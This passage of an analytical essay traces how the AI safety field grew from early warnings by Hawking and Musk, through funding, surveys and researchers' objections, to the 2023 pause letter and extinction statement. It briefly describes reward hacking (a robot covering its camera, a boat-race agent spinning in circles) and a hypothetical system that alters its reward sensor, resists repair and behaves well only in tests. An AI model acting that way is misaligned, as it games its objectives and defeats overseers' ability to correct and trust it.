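These donations don't belong in the total for AI safety research. OpenAI did some of that research, but its main project was to build advanced AI, and by the time of the trial it was worth $852 billion. Musk's fear of AI thus helped start one of the leading companies developing it. Someone who thinks more competition between AI companies makes an accident more likely could consider this the most harmful result of the early warnings.

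### Restating the problem for machine learning researchers

Money alone would not have given machine learning researchers a problem they knew how to work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning the concerns of philosophers such as Bostrom into a technical agenda. Its lead author was Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy to assess the 2015 proposals. He and his co-authors set out five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

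- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering its camera.
- Scalable oversight: its owner cannot check everything it does, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: it should try new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

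Several of these problems are small versions of older, more alarming scenarios. Bostrom had imagined a machine whose only goal is making paperclips, and which uses up everything people need to live because nobody told it to value anything else. Roytburg and Miller connect this scenario to negative side effects, and scalable oversight to supervising a superintelligence.

Reward hacking has the same range. A few weeks earlier, Karnofsky had explained it using a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by maximising its score. A much more capable system with access to the outside world might find that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward, then resist anyone who tried to repair the sensor. The system might also behave well in every test, because it would need a lot of real-world data to find this strategy.

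A researcher could study the paper's robot without believing in superintelligence. That made the subject easier to work on inside a machine learning department, where researchers are judged on whether they can define a problem precisely and run experiments on it. No endorsement from a physicist or entrepreneur could do that. The paper was not entirely separate from the endorsements, though, since its lead author already knew the funders and applicants whom Musk's money had brought together.

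### How the field grew

Estimates of the field's size are rough. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* counts the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. It puts annual growth since 2020 at 21% for the technical group and 30% for the rest. Working backwards from those rates gives about 230 technical researchers and 135 others in 2020, or about 365 people in total five years after Musk's gift.

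Such counts depend on what qualifies as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, and argue that many safety researchers and organisations talk as if the field were narrower. A count based on the simple view would be much larger, because it would include work on biased hiring software and wrongful arrests.

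Funding has grown faster than headcount. EA Crux Project estimates that philanthropists gave $110–130 million in 2024, around 50 times the yearly spending of the 2015 programme, although that programme was only part of the field's budget. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker whose leader changed his mind. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. If endorsements helped to persuade Karnofsky, they may have indirectly brought in many times more than Musk's $10 million.

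Reliance on a few wealthy donors has also made funding unstable. Musk paused his payments to OpenAI in 2017. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist causes, including AI safety, through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved that same year when his exchange went bankrupt.

Applications have risen fastest of all. Transformer reports that MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received roughly 20 times as many applications as three years before, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. According to EA Crux Project, 37% of the people who took a 2022 course run by the training organisation BlueDot now work full-time in AI safety. But people who enrol in such a course are already interested in the field, so the figure is weak evidence of what first attracted them.

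On the philosophy podcast *Overthink* (*Episode 101*), the researcher Shazeda Ahmed said that many people entering AI safety had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. She said they usually read blogs, then books such as *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers also credit the writings of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as an influence, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction.

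Hawking and Musk do not appear in these accounts as reasons for joining. The accounts may understate their influence, because someone who credits Bostrom's book may have bought it after Musk recommended it. Ahmed's description also comes from her research on the community, not from a survey of a representative sample. A good survey would ask people where they first heard of the subject as well as what convinced them.

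### Would the money and people have come anyway?

AI improved enormously over the same years, and that alone might have drawn funders and researchers to AI safety. This explanation is weakest for the 2015 grants. Musk and Open Philanthropy were the only funders of that round, and Open Philanthropy gave in response to Musk's donation, so without him the competition would not have happened that year. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winning projects would have found money elsewhere, but far from clear that most would have.

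Open Philanthropy's later spending on AI safety may well have happened without the endorsements. Karnofsky began his investigation in January 2014, before the physicists' article, Musk's tweets or Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By June he was already guessing that the lack of activity on AI risk was a mistake, and he hoped to make the subject a priority. Excitement about deep learning then removed one of his main objections. The endorsements may have made him act a year or two sooner and with more confidence. He describes the reaction to *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic change in his view, so he might not have reached the same position as soon without them.

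Without Musk, OpenAI's founders might have found other backers. Altman hoped to recruit Gates as a donor, and other donors eventually gave the non-profit about twice as much as Musk did. By early 2017 OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing, far more than any of its donors had provided. Musk's money and name probably mattered most in the first two years, when OpenAI was recruiting staff and had little else to offer investors or employees.

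The timing suggests that progress in AI did more than these endorsements to attract researchers. Applications to MATS multiplied after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, eight years after Hawking's BBC interview. Ahmed recalled on Overthink that ChatGPT suddenly made many sceptics on the fringes of the community very concerned. But leading AI researchers issued new warnings within months of ChatGPT's release, and the application figures don't distinguish the effect of those warnings from that of ChatGPT itself.

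Research on AI ethics, which concerns harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions, offers a rough comparison because it had no endorser as famous as Hawking. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model to pick out work on safety or ethics. They classified 2,874 papers as purely about safety and 2,959 as purely about ethics. If celebrity had been the main reason people entered safety research, one might expect many more safety papers than ethics papers.

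The comparison is imperfect because two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, which inflates the count of ethics papers, and because scandals over facial recognition and hiring software also gave ethics researchers publicity. Some of the safety papers concern ordinary reliability, which engineers would have studied anyway. A better test would compare the careers of applicants who narrowly won a grant in 2015 with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. It would measure the effect of the money but not of the publicity.

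### A close-knit field

The people who did come formed an unusually tight community. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, take career advice from the same network, join an AI company, and then read and write research on the network's forums. They also argue that this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand it to evaluate those claims, which now influence companies and governments.

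If they are right, agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than their number suggests. People who joined the field because the same books convinced them are more like Goldman's followers than independent witnesses. If a survey finds safety researchers more worried than other AI researchers, that may be partly because people who were already worried chose to enter the field.

Open Philanthropy's disclosures about the 2015 grants show close personal and professional ties between the funders and the applicants. Five applicants had links to Bostrom's institute, where one of Open Philanthropy's analysts had worked. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its executive director shared a house with two other analysts, and its previous director had become an analyst. Open Philanthropy published these ties and an expert panel chose the winners, so the disclosures are not evidence of favouritism.

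Some people within the field dispute how uniform it is. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts how a catastrophe might happen, which research would reduce the risk most and what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others, and found more disagreement than outsiders might infer. This answers the charge that everyone thinks alike about solutions, but not the charge that entrants are selected for believing in the danger, since all 17 already worked on AI safety.

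Ethics research is nearly as insular as safety research. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers. Some of the separation began with other academics, who until recently dismissed AI safety as "very fringe", according to the AI professor David Krueger in Transformer. Researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years also have a reason to avoid slow journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told the magazine that three months at the frontier of AI was like three years elsewhere.

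Others in the field accept much of the criticism and want outside checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules for documenting and verifying safety claims. In a pilot review of ten papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. With only ten papers and one rater, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%, which would still leave most findings without one.

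## Why did many machine learning researchers object, and how common was the objection?

Between 2014 and 2022, machine learning researchers made four main objections to the famous warnings: that the speakers did not know the technology, that the danger was too distant to work on, that talking about it distracted people from harm AI was already doing, and that alarm could bring bad regulation or lose the field its funding. Only the first objection is about the speakers. The second, if correct, makes the argument less urgent. The last two are about harm that making the argument in public could do even if it were sound.

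### Do the speakers know the technology?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made the most detailed case in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He complained of "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" speculating about malevolent machines. He wrote that deep learning could label a picture of a cat, but it neither helped a machine know what a cat is nor gave it goals. A Roomba circles a patch of floor when its sensor detects the sound of dirt, but it does not distinguish a person from any other obstacle. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need an intention to do harm, a deep understanding of people, and tools good enough to outmanoeuvre them. He thought each of these was much harder to build than an aircraft that can land on a branch, which engineers had managed only after a century of powered flight,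 and he expected all three to take centuries.

Other critics also objected that the people issuing warnings did not work in AI. Yann LeCun said that most people who asked whether a superintelligent AI might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists", as quoted in Ramez Naam's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom "who possess no formal training in the field", as The Irish Times reported in *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win* (2017). When Musk called for regulation in the summer of 2017, Brooks told an MIT audience that people who issued such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call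 for AI regulation*. He added that people who did work in AI knew how hard it was to get anything working as a product.

This is a good reason to treat Hawking's endorsement as almost no evidence either way, but not a reason to think the argument is false. It doesn't apply to Stuart Russell, who worked in AI and co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking. Calo was also judging what AI could do from outside the field.

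Brooks weakened the objection himself when he cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala to show that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala had examined 95 predictions made since 1950 and found no difference between those of experts and non-experts. If that is right, working in AI gave Brooks no advantage over Musk in guessing the date. In a comment reproduced in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), Sotala pointed out that Brooks had gone straight from saying everyone was guessing to saying confidently that human-level AI was too far off to worry about. Sotala thought the study supported less confidence in both directions.

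Critics of Brooks's argument replied that he had refuted the wrong claim, since Bostrom and Russell were worried about machines that pursue the goals people give them. Like Brooks, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued against the fear that a clever machine would invent its own goals, saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". In an answer to Brooks and others that MIRI also quotes, Russell explained that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them (k < n), it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. For example, a system told only to maximise a farm's harvest might drain the river that supplies a downstream town's drinking water.

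But such a system would need to plan very well in the real world, and Brooks had given evidence that machines of the time could not. If we set aside the idea of a malevolent robot, the two sides mostly disagree about how soon anyone could build such a planner and whether research should start before then.

### Is the danger too distant to work on?

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain project and later led research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about AI wiping out humanity to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars", according to The Dispatch. The comparison leaves open whether the problem will one day be real. But no one has lived on Mars, so anyone who tried to solve overcrowding there now would have to guess what a colony would look like, and would probably solve the wrong problem.

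Karnofsky had long given weight to a similar argument, that AI methods would change so much before AI could transform the world that early technical work would be useless. By 2016 he gave it less weight, because he had come to think there was at least a 10% chance of such AI within 20 years, and because conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that some were worth working on however long such AI took to arrive.

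MIRI answered that safe AI might take longer to build than AI. A 200-year wait for general AI would be little comfort if safe general AI were 250 years away. This answer works only if early research can shorten that gap, and Ng's comparison implies that it can't. So the disagreement is less about when general AI will arrive than about whether anyone can make useful progress on a system before seeing it.

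Etzioni later proposed waiting for specific warning signs, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a person in conversation. This is a better rule than "not yet" because people can check it. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that engineers would have to solve limited versions of AI safety before deploying such cars and doctors, and that whether their solutions would work for more general systems is a separate question.

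A warning sign is also useful only if it leaves time to act. In January 2016, DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go, years before most leading researchers expected it. Two weeks earlier, LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*).

### Distraction and regulation

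Michael Littman, the computer scientist who had compared early safeguards to airbags designed before cars, told Naam's readers that they had better things to worry about, such as trading algorithms that could crash the economy and power grids that could overreact to fluctuations and cut off electricity to large areas. Etzioni made the same complaint in an interview. According to its headline on AI2's page *Oren Etzioni*, asking whether AI is evil "distracts us from the real concerns".

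Calo directed the objection at Musk personally. In Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, he said it was always interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing us when a person had died in a self-driving car Musk built. That is a fair criticism of Musk's priorities, but it doesn't affect whether Bostrom's argument is sound.

The general objection assumes that concern about a distant danger takes attention or money from present ones. There is little evidence of this in research. Musk's 2015 grants also paid for work on the economic effects of AI, and conference papers on AI ethics later kept pace with those on safety. Some work addresses both present and distant dangers. Metz reports that OpenAI trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game, and it earned them by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. This is a small,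 present-day case of the problem Russell described. Distraction is more plausible in newspapers and legislatures, which can take up fewer issues at once than research can, but nobody in this debate measured it.

Mark Zuckerberg raised the objection about regulation and lost benefits in July 2017, when he called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible". He thought panic so early in AI's development could threaten advances such as self-driving cars and AI in health care. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

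Some people who took the risk seriously agreed with part of this objection. Karnofsky thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He was interested in funding institutions that could credibly analyse whether regulation was advisable, even if they ended up only arguing against it. The objectors did not reject all rules. Etzioni published proposals for regulating AI in *The New York Times* in September 2017, and Brooks (2017) called Etzioni's ideas about regulating the deployment of AI "rather sensible".

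The reaction that researchers feared did not happen in those years. In a 2016 report, the White House had already declined to base current policy on superintelligence, and companies and governments were increasing their spending on AI. The best-known collapse in AI funding, in Britain after the Lighthill report of 1973, followed disappointment with the field's results. That history suggests that overpromising threatened researchers' funding at least as much as exaggerated fears did.

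### Etzioni's survey

In a 2016 exchange in *MIT Technology Review* about what experts believed, Etzioni objected to Bostrom's use of expert surveys. He also ran his own. That March, AAAI, the field's main scientific association, sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 fellows who replied (41%), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

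Etzioni combined the last two answers and reported that 92% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He also quoted respondents' comments, several of which appear in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. One fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "But not never." Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

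Russell, one of the 80, had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to find himself counted among the experts who saw no threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked about a threat, and that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being near. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that his headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

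Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference. Someone who expects superintelligence in 60 years would tick the same box whether they thought it would probably kill everyone or be harmless. The 54 people who ticked that box therefore provide no evidence either way about danger. Only the 20 who answered "never", a quarter of the respondents, can be counted as rejecting a threat from superintelligence. The survey was good evidence against the claim that experts thought superintelligence was imminent, but Bostrom had not made that claim. Etzioni accepted the distinction elsewhere, telling Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more.

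Dafoe and Russell also overreached in places. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. That shows an eminent expert can be badly wrong about the future, but examples of technologies that never arrived are just as easy to find. They also wrote that more than half the respondents in Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave a bad outcome a probability of at least 15%. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, and bad outcomes included ones far short of catastrophe.

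Etzioni responded on 2 November and apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He said he had also apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. He stood by his data and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

### How many researchers objected?

AI researchers disagreed about the danger long before any celebrity mentioned it. In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. He asked them about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered considered the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

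In 2015 two bloggers argued about expert opinion by listing names. Naam observed that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quoted four AI researchers who were all dismissive of the risk. He noted that he was not an AI researcher either, though he had managed some. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and Irving Good. He accepted only prominent AI professors and industry scientists who had made several strong statements about a near-term "singularity", extreme risk, or both.

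Alexander's list disproved the claim that no real expert was concerned, but it could not show how many were. He had looked only for people on one side, as Naam apparently had on the other. More than 1,600 researchers published at the two main machine learning conferences in 2015, so a view held by 1% of them would have had more supporters than Alexander listed. His criteria also allowed in people who expected superhuman machines without fearing them, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to robots succeeding humanity. Alexander worried that the list would make the field look split into two camps. He thought that the sceptics' main points were that AI was nowhere near human level and that banning research would be foolish, and that leading believers in the risk agreed with both.

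Surveys avoid hand-picking, but people can still decline to answer them. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, before the famous warnings. One group was the highly cited scientists whose answers Muehlhauser quoted in 2014. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, and the table shows the average probabilities they gave the two worst.

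| Group | Replies | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom report that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad outcome. But two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended specialist conferences, at least some of which Müller and Bostrom had organised. The two more technical groups put the chance at about one in five. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three responded.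 Those three did not expect human-level AI especially late, but three answers are too few to rule out that many people like Dreyfus stayed away.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed a more typical group, contacting 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences. They paid respondents and left the subject out of the invitation so that it would not attract people with strong views. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The median respondent put the chance of a bad outcome from machines that outperform humans at every task at 10%, and the chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction, at 5%.

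Respondents also read an excerpt from Russell's argument. Only 11% said it did not point to a real problem, and 19% said the problem was real but unimportant. The remaining 70% considered it at least moderately important, though only 5% put it among the most important problems in the field. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on the field's other problems, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Asked about AI safety research in general, 48% wanted society to give it higher priority and 12% wanted lower.

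Ng's objection was far more common than outright dismissal. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that people who said real AI researchers didn't believe in safety research were "just empirically wrong", and disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend. He suspected that many respondents had accepted the premises but avoided the conclusion because acting on it would look weird. Their answers may also have been consistent, since a researcher can think a problem is important and still expect someone with better tools to solve it more easily in 20 years.

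The survey probably missed some hostility among senior researchers. Non-respondents averaged 11.1 years in the field and 4,528 citations, compared with 8.6 years and about 2,740 citations for respondents. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but the best-known objectors were senior and highly cited. The Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Bostrom's institute all supported the study, which might have put off sceptics who found out. Alexander conceded in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that people who thought the issue was stupid might have ignored both surveys.

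The survey also did not cover everyone likely to object. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that a later survey in the same series left out AI ethics conferences. Grace and colleagues had also left them out, so they may have undercounted people who saw superintelligence as a distraction from present harms.

In early 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff asked for 35 conversations with AI and machine learning researchers they did not know well, making a particular effort to find critics. They had held 25 of them by the time Karnofsky described the results. Only a couple of the researchers were highly sceptical, fewer than the staff had expected. Most of the others had not thought much about the subject but seemed broadly supportive. However, a few prominent researchers who Karnofsky thought might be highly sceptical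 had declined to talk.

If all ten of the missing people were strong sceptics, they and the couple of strong sceptics the staff did meet would make up about a third of the 35. That is an upper limit for this group, provided the other 23 were frank. They spoke in confidence, but they had a reason to be polite because the foundation was planning to fund research in their field.

### Did the famous warnings make researchers reluctant to speak?

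Karnofsky feared that alarming coverage would make researchers hostile to any discussion of risk. There is some evidence of how this could have happened. MIRI complained in early 2015 that most researchers were hearing the arguments second-hand, through "melodramatic headlines and tweets". Brooks's attack on malevolent AI is consistent with this, since it is a much better reply to the films and headlines than to Bostrom.

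The dispute was still heated in March 2018, when Brooks debated the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris at an Amazon conference in Palm Springs. "This is something you have made up," Brooks told Harris, according to a recording Metz obtained. Etzioni then came up from the audience and criticised Harris for three minutes, saying that among AI scientists the case for worrying now about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". Yet in 1994 Etzioni had co-written what became one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, according to a comment on LessWrong's *Etzioni*. That paper did not discuss superintelligence. He evidently did not object to safety research as such, but it is unclear whether the later claims or the people making them put him off.

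Researchers were already reluctant before the celebrities spoke. In 2013, Karnofsky's contacts told him that colleagues feared seeming unserious. Alexander recalls that in 2007 people usually told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. After Hawking, Musk and Gates had spoken, he wrote, people asked for real AI experts instead. If his memory is accurate, the famous outsiders got people to listen and also gave critics a new and better objection.

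Other evidence suggests that speaking became easier. Allan Dafoe, who had moved to Bostrom's institute, told Metz in 2018 that people could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". He had an interest in saying so, but by then DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety research groups, and LeCun and Etzioni had attended the Future of Life Institute's January 2017 conference on AI risk. The surveys of 2013 and 2016 show no obvious change in private opinion, though they covered different groups and are only roughly comparable. Because the answers were anonymous, they also don't show whether respondents felt free to say the same thing under their own names.

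Russell believed that many researchers did not object. He said that senior colleagues who had never shown any concern in public privately thought the field needed to take the issue very seriously. They may have kept quiet because they were embarrassed to be associated with Musk's comparison of AI to a demon, or for more personal reasons. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2015 letter and became far more worried later, said in remarks quoted by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, that it is hard on the ego to accept that one's life's work may be very dangerous. He said he had not wanted to think about it too much and suspected that the same was true of others.

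## What changed in 2023, when leading AI researchers gave the same warning?

Critics could dismiss Hawking and Musk because neither worked on AI. That objection did not apply to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both had signed the mild open letter of 2015, but neither campaigned about the risk of catastrophe until 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then a stronger model, GPT-4. Two non-profits published warnings that spring, about ten weeks apart, with different texts and signatories.

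### The pause letter

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause. The institute had avoided superintelligence in its 2015 letter, but now it asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on synthetic media and public money for technical AI safety research.

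The institute's list of prominent signatories begins with the AI professors Bengio, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, followed by Musk, Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Reporters mostly led with Musk. Fortune (2023) opened its story with him and Wozniak, and Reuters ran the headline *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

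Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added other people's names. One was the Chinese president's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some genuine signatories also retreated from their positions. The institute tightened its checks and said the names at the top were all real. The total eventually reached 31,810, but like the total for the 2015 letter, it is a poor guide to expert opinion.

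No leading laboratory announced a pause. The institute instead cited two reactions from the same week. UNESCO urged governments to adopt a global framework for AI ethics, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The Center's president had signed the letter, so its complaint was not an independent response.

### The extinction statement

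On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A short preface explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The Center wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that worried experts would know about each other's worries and know that others knew too. Anonymous surveys could not do that for researchers who feared seeming unserious.

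Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety labels more than half of the first 50 signatories as AI scientists. The others include Bill Gates, a US congressman and the climate writer Bill McKibben. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. It also notes that no leader from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had signed.

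The statement was easier to agree with than the pause letter. At least six of those 50 people are also among the pause letter's prominent signatories, but none of the three chief executives is. The head of a laboratory could sign the statement without stopping anything. It gives no probability or date, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it too. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had played down the risks in 2015, also signed. He may have changed his mind, or he may just have thought the subject deserved attention. The Center's headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the statement itself.

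Although the warning put researchers first, the news coverage did not. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* attributed the warning to "industry leaders" and named the three chief executives before Hinton and Bengio. Still, the story was now about people who made AI, so critics could not dismiss the warning by saying that the people behind it had never built any.

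Governments paid more attention than they had to the earlier warnings. The White House, which had set the subject aside in 2016, was discussing existential risk by late 2023. So were Downing Street and the European Parliament, as *Big bang, low bar* notes. In November, Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Hinton's and Bengio's names probably helped, but so did ChatGPT, which officials could try for themselves. The two documents also came too close together and differed in too many ways for anyone to tell how much the order of the names affected the reaction.

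### What Hinton's departure was worth

In early May, between the two documents, Hinton announced that he had left Google. Newser reports that he left because he felt the company had abandoned caution to compete with ChatGPT. But Hinton said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted responsibly. He had once expected AI more capable than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

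People took Hinton's departure from Google as a costly signal, an action that someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to take. A hypothetical example shows how much stronger evidence a resignation can be than an interview. Suppose a researcher of Hinton's standing would come to fear AI with probability 60% if the danger were real and 30% if it were not. If 50% of fearful researchers would give an alarming interview, and 30% of the others would do so because they liked the attention, an interview would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, meaning it would be about 1.2 times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. If 10% of fearful researchers would resign in order to speak, and only 1% of the others would, a resignation would have a ratio of about 1.7. A reader who initially gave the danger a 10% chance of being real would raise that to about 11% after the interview or 16%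 after the resignation.

No sacrifice could raise the ratio above 2 in this example. A sacrifice is evidence that the researcher is sincerely afraid, but even if readers were certain of that, the fear would be only twice as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. How strongly the fear counts as evidence of danger depends on how good the researcher's judgment is.

It matters that Hinton had not worked on AI safety. He knew a great deal about how neural networks learn, which is useful for judging how quickly they might improve but less useful for judging whether a very capable system would resist correction. Many AI experts in Field's survey had never heard of the standard argument that it would. Bengio was in much the same position in 2023. LeCun shared their background but was not persuaded, and his disagreement counts as evidence if their warnings do. Hinton was also 75, so leaving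 Google was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in mid-career.

Later warnings have come from people closer to the newest systems. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

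### Do the signatories profit from the warning?

Once leading researchers had signed, critics turned to the signatories' motives. A writer in Undark asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that executives find it cheaper to discuss a hypothetical threat than to fix the harm their products already do. People also accused Musk of using the pause letter to slow his competitors. Tegmark called the accusation "quite hilarious", but Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

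By the affiliations on the Center's list, 20 of the first 50 signatories of the extinction statement worked for companies that build AI. A reader who thinks those 20 would have signed whether or not the danger was real should not count their signatures as evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1). That leaves 30, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. It is also unclear whether commercial interest favors signing. Talk of extinction can make a product sound powerful, but it also makes regulation more likely, and Meta's leaders, who declined to sign, had products to protect too.

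Some critics argue that the warnings feed hype and investment, regardless of the motive behind them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about existential risk. This explanation fits the order of events better, since the investment was already arriving when the two documents appeared.

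### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

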